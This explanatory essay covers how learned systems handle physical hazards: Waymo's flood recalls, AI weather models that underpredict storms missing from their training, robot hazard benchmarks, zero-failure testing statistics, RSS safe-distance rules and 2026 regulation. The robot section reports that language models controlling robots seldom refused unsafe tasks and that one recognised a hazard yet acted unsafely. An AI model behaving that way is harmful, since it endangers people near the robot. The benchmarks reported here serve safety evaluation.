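On 20 April 2026, one of Waymo's driverless taxis, with no one inside, came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reported to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed" (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The water swept the car away, and it was recovered from Salado Creek days later, as Pope (2026) reported for the local television station KSAT.

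Slowing down is a sensible response to shallow water, because tyres can skim over it at speed, but it doesn't stop a car from floating. If the underside of a car were flat and watertight, the car would float in water of depth

h = c + m / (ρA)

where c is the ground clearance, m is the car's mass, A is the area of its underside and ρ is the density of water, 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre. A 2,000-kilogram car with an underside of eight square metres and a clearance of 20 centimetres would float in 45 centimetres of water. At about 33 centimetres, the water already carries half the car's weight, which leaves the tyres with roughly half their grip. Speed does not appear in the formula. "Slow down for water" is therefore a heuristic that works for puddles and fails in floods.

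The car behaved as if it followed such a heuristic, but that doesn't show what its software contained. The recall report describes the defect as a tendency, on faster roads, to slow but not stop after detecting water that may be too deep, and it leaves the space for the cause blank. The software may have misjudged the depth, given the danger too little weight, or avoided stopping because a stationary car on a fast road could be hit. The car detected a hazard and responded inadequately, but it is still unclear whether it also lacked some knowledge of what deep water does to a car.

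### Weather limits, and another flood

The recall covered all 3,791 vehicles with the driverless versions of Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation software. On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted when and where its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes. NHTSA noted in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the final remedy was still in development, and it required an amended report. The Next Web called the interim measure a software patch, which is misleading because the filings describe no change in how a car would respond to a flood, only restrictions that made it less likely to encounter one.

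On 20 May, another empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. The next day Waymo announced that it had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. San Antonio had been without service since late April. Carscoops reports that Waymo said rain fell so quickly that the car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued an alert.

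A restriction based on weather alerts helps only if the alerts arrive before the flooding. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that these alerts were only one of its inputs, but did not answer a question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main. The newspaper also quotes a passenger whose taxi got stuck in a flooded church car park while pulling over for safety.

On 10 November, *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) still described the fix as work in progress. Eight days later, a storm flooded parts of San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manhole covers and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Several of the company's cars caused traffic jams that day, and it suspended its service, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco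 after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). Stopping is a much safer mistake than driving on, but it still obstructs other road users, possibly including ambulances. To do better, a car would have to judge which water it can cross.

Perception and action can both be at fault, as in a second Waymo recall. After its cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways, Waymo changed its software to recognise the zones better and to give them more weight relative to other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

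### Why the average barely changes

Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these accidents might suggest. Hawkins reports that, by the company's own figure, its cars are in 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than cars with human drivers.

A record this good is compatible with a missing rule about floods, because a crash rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …

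Here p₁ is the share of miles driven in one kind of condition and r₁ is the crash rate in that condition. If floods make up a tiny share of the miles, even a very high crash rate in floods hardly affects the overall rate. Suppose that, over a given distance, human drivers would have had 1,000 crashes with serious injuries and Waymo's cars had 50, a reduction of 95 per cent. If Waymo's cars had driven into ten more floods and seriously injured someone each time, they would have had 60 such crashes, and the reduction would still be 94 per cent.

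The San Antonio and Atlanta accidents added less than that, because both cars were empty. Suspending service in storms is a reasonable way to protect people, but it also reduces the share of miles driven near floods, so the average contains even less evidence about how the cars handle deep water.

The average is still a good reason to trust the cars on an ordinary day. People drive into floods too, and a fair comparison would count how often each kind of driver continues after reaching a flooded road. But Waymo estimated that all the recalled vehicles had the defect, so a single storm could lead every car in a city to make the same mistake, while human drivers vary more and some will turn back.

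### Forecasting storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting offers a cleaner test, because researchers can choose which events a model learns from. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture in short time steps. A learned model, which has no equations of motion built in, takes the current state of the atmosphere and directly predicts a later one, typically six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as its next input.

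Many learned models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Their training data therefore largely follow physical laws, much as the orbit networks' data did.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on several versions of the weather data from 1979 to 2015. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but missing from the record. In one version, they removed every moment when sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above, because stronger storms have lower pressure at their centre. As a control, they removed a quarter of the data at random but kept the strong storms. Two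 further versions each lacked strong storms in only one ocean region.

They trained five copies of the model on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, defined here as storms with a pressure below 970 hectopascals.

| Strong storms missing from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| None (random data removed instead) | About the same |
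| All tropical regions | Far too weak, with pressure barely falling below 980 |
| Western Pacific only | Storms there intensified, many to below 970; 3 of 13 forecasts as good as with full training |
| North Atlantic only | Storms there intensified, many to below 970 |

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 85 mph in 24 hours. Almost all forecasts by AI models trained on strong storms reached Category 5, about a day late. Every forecast by the models trained without such storms showed Lee weakening at first, then slowly recovering to a moderate Category 3. Nothing in the output indicated that the forecast was unreliable. These models predicted global weather and cyclone paths about as accurately as the others, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem.

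Sun and colleagues also started some forecasts when a storm was already stronger than any tropical storm in the reduced training data. The model received the correct state but still predicted that the storm would weaken towards the familiar range. This suggests that it lacked knowledge of how such strong storms develop. A network might also process an unfamiliar input badly from the start, but the effect on the forecast is the same.

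The regional results are more encouraging. A model trained without strong Atlantic storms could use what it had learned from strong storms in other tropical regions. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics did not help in the same way, although the training data contained plenty of them. Those systems get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing water. FourCastNet seems to have generalised across regions with similar physics, but not from weak tropical storms to strong ones.

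### Good forecasts without the balance of forces

In a real cyclone, wind and pressure are closely linked. Away from the surface, the inward push from the pressure difference nearly balances the effects of the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and f depends on latitude. For a wind of 50 metres per second at 50 kilometres from the centre, with f at 0.00005 per second, the right side is 0.05 + 0.0025, so the surface must rise by about 5.4 metres for each kilometre away from the centre. For a wind of 40 metres per second, the figure is 3.5 metres.

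Within about 200 kilometres of a storm's centre, FourCastNet's forecasts did not keep this balance, even when it had trained on all the storms. The version that forecast Category 5 storms well followed the balance no more closely than the version that failed, so better prediction did not bring the model closer to the physical law, as with the orbit networks. This also suggests that adding the missing balance might not be enough to produce good forecasts of unseen storms.

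Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, an early model that takes little enough compute to train 25 times. They expect newer models to have the same weakness because they learn in a similar way, but they haven't tested this.

### Records, averages and newer models

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares several learned models with HRES, a physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The comparison covers every case in 2020 when heat, cold or wind at a location on land broke the 1979–2017 record for that month. There were about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records, although one heatwave can account for many records because each location is counted separately.

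Most of the learned models had smaller errors than HRES across all weather, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length, especially in the first few days. The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. A model that could never forecast above an old record of 40 degrees would be one degree too low at 41 and three too low at 43. The learned models behaved as if they had a similar but less strict limit.

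Comparing models only on cases when a record was broken could favour a model that predicts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases that the models had forecast as records, and HRES still performed better.

The low forecasts may also come from how the models were trained. The learned models in this study give a single forecast and are trained to reduce squared error, which favors predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If 38 and 44 degrees are equally likely, the best forecast by that measure is 41. This could explain some of the error on records, but not the results of the cyclone experiment, where models with the same training goal did well or badly depending on which storms were in their training data.

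Newer learned models produce many possible forecasts instead of one average. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these models on 178 tropical cyclones. For 41 storms in 2025, one model, FGN, predicted the location better than ECMWF's physics-based set of forecasts in about 90 per cent of cases. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately but tended to underestimate their speed, while the physics-based forecasts stayed closer to the reference. Although FGN's storms were too weak, their wind and pressure varied together realistically.

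These results are consistent with the cyclone experiment, because a storm's path depends mainly on large-scale winds, which are not rare, and nobody had removed strong storms from these models' training data. ERA5 underestimates the winds in cyclones, so some of the remaining error may come from the data rather than from a failure to extrapolate. The evidence supports caution about learned models' forecasts of intensity, but it no longer supports a general claim that they are bad at extremes.

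Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and learned models in parallel. The two are already connected. The versions of FGN and GenCast that Chalumeau and colleagues tested on the 2025 storms were trained first on ERA5 and then on the starting conditions that ECMWF prepares for its physics-based forecasts. Physics-based models could also simulate storms stronger than any on record, which could then be used to train learned models. Two researchers from the study of records told Physics World (2026) that they are working on learned models that forecast extremes better, possibly by combining the two approaches in one system.

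### Hazards in the home

A household robot needs to know that a box may be too heavy to lift and that it shouldn't hand hot coffee to a child. Both examples come from *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), which bases its test on accounts of real injuries and on robots' operating limits.

Those limits matter because the same object can be safe for one robot and dangerous for another. Suppose a robot of mass M stands on a base whose front edge is a distance b ahead of its centre of gravity, and it holds a box of mass m at a distance d beyond that edge. It tips over if

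m × d > M × b

Suppose a 40-kilogram robot's centre of mass is 0.2 metres horizontally from the edge of its base. If it holds a box 0.6 metres beyond that edge, it tips if the box weighs more than about 13 kilograms. A picture of the box doesn't show its mass, so a robot can recognise the box perfectly and still lack the information to decide whether to lift it. Jindal and colleagues trained models to reason explicitly about limits given in their instructions, and this made the models better at keeping to those limits.

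Answering a question about a hazard is easier than avoiding the hazard while moving. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tests this difference with 91 hazardous household scenes based on safety standards and insurance surveys. The model controls a robot and keeps receiving information as the task proceeds. In one example, GPT-6 Astra recognised a risk when asked about it but did not behave safely when controlling the robot.

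In about half of the episodes that ended in harm, the agents built on vision-language models mentioned neither the hazard nor the person or thing at risk. This suggests a failure to notice, although a model may detect something without mentioning it. In the other half, the agents mentioned at least one of the two but still caused harm. Some of these cases may be failures to act on a known danger, but an agent can mention a child without recognising that the child could get burned.

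*EmbodiSafety* (2026) scores separately whether a model chooses the right kind of response, identifies the risk and proposes a workable next step. It found safety deficiencies across 16 models. Fine-tuning improved the complete decisions of two small Qwen models, but the training examples and the test came from the same project, so the gain may be smaller in unfamiliar homes.

*Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six language models control of a two-armed robot and four unsafe instructions involving a doll, a burner, a toaster and a brick. The tasks could endanger people nearby, for example by starting a fire, but on three of the four, no model refused more than 5 per cent of the time. The low refusal rates don't show whether the models failed to predict the danger or predicted it and complied anyway.

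The same project found that newer models are much better at handling objects. On ordinary tasks such as stacking bowls, Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. A clumsy robot may fail to carry out a dangerous instruction, so a model's failure to refuse one becomes more serious as its handling improves. These are all staged tests and don't measure how often robots injure people.

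### Why the three cases need different remedies

In each case, a system treated a dangerous situation much like a milder one. The car slowed as it might for a puddle, the weather model forecast a Category 5 storm as a Category 3, and the robot controllers handled a potential fire as an ordinary household task. These mistakes are hard to notice in time because the behaviour looks normal until damage occurs.

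The time available to correct an error varies greatly between applications. A forecaster who doubts a learned model has hours or days to compare it with a physics-based one. A self-driving car approaching a flood has seconds, and a robot holding hot coffee may have less. Waymo's fallback was to keep its cars off the road, which protects passengers but doesn't help a car that has already reached the water.

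The weather model improved when it was given examples of strong storms, even ones from another ocean. More pictures of floods might not have helped the car in San Antonio, because it had already identified the water as possibly too deep to cross. It needed to stop unless it could confirm that the water was shallow enough.

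## How can a learned system be shown to respect physical limits?

Failure-free testing can show that a learned system rarely goes wrong in the conditions tested. To show that it will respect a physical limit in conditions it seldom meets, such as a flood, developers need evidence about that particular limit, and often a check that works independently of the learned part. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted rules that require carmakers to argue in detail that a driverless system is safe but set no numerical standard for the argument.

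### What failure-free testing can prove

Suppose a robot carries 300 cups of coffee without spilling any. If it really spilled one cup in 100, the chance of such a run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The run therefore supports, at 95 per cent confidence, a spill rate below 1 per cent. The general version is called the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, they support a failure rate below

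3 / n

The 3 comes from setting the chance of a perfect run, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 0.05. For a small failure rate p, this gives n ≈ −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p.

Road deaths are so rare that n, here the number of miles driven without a death, has to be very large. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives a US rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles for 2023. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse than human drivers, driverless cars would have to cover 3 / 0.0000000126 miles, or about 240 million, without a death. The required distance grows as human drivers get safer. At the estimated 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, it is about 273 million miles.

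In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock reached a similar figure of 275 million miles. They calculated that 100 cars would need 12.5 years to drive that far, running day and night at 25 mph, and concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Fleets have grown since then, and at the same pace the 3,791 vehicles in Waymo's flood recall would cover the distance in about four months.

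The test is also hard to pass. A fleet as safe as human drivers would cause an average of three deaths in 240 million miles, so it would have only a 5 per cent chance of causing none. A fleet with a tenth of the human death rate would pass about 74 per cent of the time. If a fleet causes one death, it needs about 375 million miles to pass. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent takes 8.8 billion miles if that rate is close to the human one. Injuries are much easier to study, because human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. About four million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that a fleet is as safe as human drivers in this respect.

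### When a good record stops applying

The rule of three assumes that future trials resemble past ones. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a system safety mailing list, Thomas (2016) pointed out that a comparison with human drivers requires "the same range and frequency of conditions". Miles on empty, dry roads therefore add little to such a comparison.

Even a representative record contains little evidence about rare hazards. Suppose one mile in 100,000 crosses a flooded road. A record of 240 million miles then includes 2,400 flooded miles. If the cars got through all of them safely, the rule of three would support only the claim that the failure rate is below one in 800 flooded miles.

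Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that testing has to start again if a developer changes even one line of a driverless car's planning code, because the change may have introduced a new failure. They want driverless cars to be 1,000 times safer than human drivers, and estimate that demonstrating this would take 30 billion miles of driving after each change. All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driving systems, and were proposing an alternative to counting miles.

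Their position is too strict for small, well-understood changes, since correcting one map does not invalidate the evidence from every earlier mile. It is more persuasive for retrained networks, because retraining can erase information, as it did in one of the orbit networks.

Simulation can supply billions of miles of test driving cheaply, but someone has to show that the simulator is accurate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator can correctly predict how one version of the driving software will perform and be wrong about the next. If the new version makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers, and the simulated drivers don't react to it, the simulator will miss the resulting crashes.

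### Physical rules around a learned controller

Engineers can write down a physical limit and enforce it from outside the network, instead of testing whether the network has learned it. An external rule leaves the network unchanged and restricts only what the car or robot does, unlike built-in physics, which requires the network to learn within a fixed structure.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a set of such rules for driving, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The simplest concerns the distance a car must keep from the one in front. It assumes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car is still accelerating and takes a moment to respond. The minimum safe distance is

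d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the rear car's speed, u is the front car's speed and ρ is the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during the response time and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Take two cars at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 3 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one:

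| Term | Meaning | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| vρ | Distance the rear car covers before it responds, at its original speed | 10.0 |
| ½aρ² | Extra distance because it is still accelerating | 0.4 |
| (v + aρ)² / 2b | Distance it needs to stop from its new speed of 21.5 m/s | 57.8 |
| −u² / 2B | Distance the front car covers while stopping | −25.0 |
| d | Minimum safe distance | 43.2 |

Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response, which is to brake at a rate of at least b, after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents a rear-end collision shows that the response takes the car from one safe situation to the next without a crash, and so on indefinitely. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof, to check the rule for cars in the same lane,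 and extended the guarantee to working code.

RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, provided that other drivers behave within stated limits. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop other cars from swerving into it.

The numbers in the formula are assumptions too. If the front car brakes harder than B, the proof no longer holds. A cautious regulator could assume that the front car might stop instantly, but that raises the distance in the example to 68 metres, which would obstruct normal traffic. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) examines how variable and uncertain such quantities are on real roads. If a wet road halves the braking of both cars, the safe distance rises from 43 metres to 76, so a car that still kept to 43 would be too close.

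The rule also depends on what the car perceives. If the front car is travelling at 15 metres per second and the rear car's software estimates 20, the gap will be 11 metres too short, even though the software applies the formula correctly.

The rules give no protection against hazards they omit. On an empty, flooded road, a car can keep every safe distance while driving into deep water. Engineers could add a rule against entering water above a certain depth, but the car would need a way to measure the depth. Similarly, a household robot needs the mass of a box to apply the tipping rule from the previous section, though it might find the mass by lifting the box slightly and measuring the force.

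### Handing over to a simpler controller

An external rule needs something to enforce it while the system is running. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a common arrangement, the simplex architecture. A complex controller, which may be learned, normally drives the car, while a separate module keeps checking a condition such as the safe distance. If the condition fails, the module switches to a simple controller that carries out the proper response, and it switches back once the condition holds with some margin. The guarantee depends on the check and the simple controller, so nobody has to prove anything about the complex controller.

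Control must pass to the simple controller early enough, because the proof holds only if the controller's response begins in time. A module that checks the gap ten times a second has to allow for everything that could change in a tenth of a second. The response must also suit the danger. Braking prevents a collision with the car in front, but it doesn't help a car that is already afloat or a robot that is tipping over.

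If both controllers use the same cameras, one perception error can make both fail. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want at least two independent systems to detect every object. They say about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensing for a target of one death in a billion hours. A figure of that size is plausible. If each system fails once in 32,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that one system fails no more than once in 32,000 hours takes about 96,000 hours without a failure.

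The weak point is the assumption that the two systems fail independently. Suppose 1 per cent of hours are stormy, and each system fails in one stormy hour in 1,000 and never in good weather. Each system then fails in only one hour in 100,000 overall, easily within the limit. But both fail in the same hour in 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001 of all hours, or one in 100 million, which is ten times the target. Testing each system separately would not reveal how often they fail together.

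### Unfamiliar inputs and restricted conditions

Another kind of run-time check looks for inputs unlike the training data. The detector scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score is above a chosen threshold. A useful report of its performance includes how often it raises false alarms and its miss rate, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs that raise no alarm.

Rare hazards make false alarms a serious problem. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 99 per cent of those scenes but also raises an alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary ones. In a million scenes, it produces 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A car that stopped at every alarm would be useless, so its developers would be tempted to raise the alarm threshold and let the detector miss more unfamiliar scenes.

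A miss rate also applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar input that someone has tested. If a detector catches all 300 flooded roads that its developers left out of the training data, its miss rate for similar floods is probably below 1 per cent, but the test provides no evidence about landslides.

Some failures begin with a familiar input. When the weather model trained without strong cyclones failed to predict that a storm would intensify, the storm often still looked ordinary at the start of the forecast. A detector that examined only the input would have been unlikely to flag it. The car in San Antonio, by contrast, detected the unusual hazard but then responded badly.

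Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by limiting where and when a system operates. For driverless cars, the permitted conditions are called the operational design domain. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft UN rules require manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, road types, speeds, weather, lighting and traffic. A narrower domain is easier to test thoroughly. However, the car or its operator has to recognise when conditions have moved outside the domain, and in Atlanta the flood arrived before the weather alert.

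### What the standards ask for

An older standard for cars, ISO 26262, covers broken hardware and faulty software. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note, a car can meet the standard and still crash because of a bad driving decision, even when everything is working as designed.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers part of that gap. It concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a sensor can't judge the depth of water or nobody specified what the car should do about it. Developers must look for conditions that trigger such hazards, reduce the risk, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from situations they have not yet identified.

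UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case. This is a structured set of claims, each supported by an argument and evidence. Evidence that a car will not enter deep water might include tests of its depth estimates, proof that the software stops the car when the estimate is uncertain, and records from cars in use. The standard lists topics the case must cover, but it does not require a particular technology or set a pass mark.

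ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it specify the safety requirements for the AI component, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and keep checking performance after release.

None of these four standards requires evidence that a network represents a law of physics. A developer could include probe results in a safety case, but would still have to explain how they relate to the car's behaviour. The standards also leave much to the judgment of whoever reviews the case. A well-organised safety case can still omit a hazard, such as a burst water main, that neither the developer nor the reviewer thought of.

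### The law in late 2026

The UN rules rely on the same approach. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel texts for self-driving cars. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that one text is binding where regulators approve vehicles before sale, such as in the European Union, Japan and South Korea. The other is a common standard for countries including the United States, China and Canada, each of which decides whether to put it into national law.

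UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to provide a safety case and show that the system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must also have an audited system for managing safety and monitor the cars after release. They must report events such as collisions and driving outside the permitted conditions. The framework assumes that a car's software does not keep learning while it drives, so its record stays relevant until the next update. The drafts required that the car's behaviour "shall not cause a collision", but, as Sidley notes, they gave no quantitative performance requirements. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, describes the rules as a beginning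 and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley reported in March that no federal regulation yet specifically covered automated driving systems, and thought the country would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules. One obstacle is that US law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, while a safety case depends on judgment. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that in July the government was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

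The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, but most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties were delayed mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready.

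The amendment also means that most of the Act's high-risk duties will no longer apply directly to machinery, including factory robots. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the regulation's essential health and safety requirements still apply, although no harmonised standards on AI exist under it yet. The Act already treated road vehicles similarly, so the postponement matters less for driverless cars than the new UN rules do.

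### Must a system know the rules?

Some people would accept a good enough safety record without asking what a system knows. Doctors prescribe some medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work. Driving examiners don't ask candidates about momentum, and many people who misjudge the path of a ball leaving a curved tube drive safely for decades. A safety record also measures harm directly, whereas tests of knowledge can mislead. For example, video models have improved on a test of object permanence without learning to keep track of a hidden ball. If a fleet of driverless cars injures far fewer people than human drivers do, keeping it off the road until someone can explain its software would lead to more deaths.

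Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a system developed purely from data is hard to explain, and that if a driverless car kills someone, "we need to know the reason". The comparison with medicines is also imperfect because driving software changes with each update, while a drug stays chemically the same after its trial. A short test is enough for a human driver because the examiner can assume the driver has the everyday knowledge that people share. That assumption is unsafe for AI systems, since a model can solve research problems in physics and still misjudge a seesaw in a drawing.

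A system need not know the rules to respect a physical limit, and knowing them does not guarantee that it will. A car with a reliable distance check can keep its distance even if its network has learned nothing about braking. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in the household test showed that recognising a hazard is not enough. Evidence of what a system has learned is most useful in situations where nobody has a record or a rule to rely on, because it can help predict what the system will do.

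For known hazards, regulators can ask for more direct tests. A developer could stage 300 varied approaches to water of uncertain depth and check whether the car stops. If it stopped every time, the rule of three would support a failure rate below 1 per cent in similar water, regardless of what the software has learned about floating. The developer could also repeat the trials after every major update, which would hardly be possible with 240 million miles of driving.
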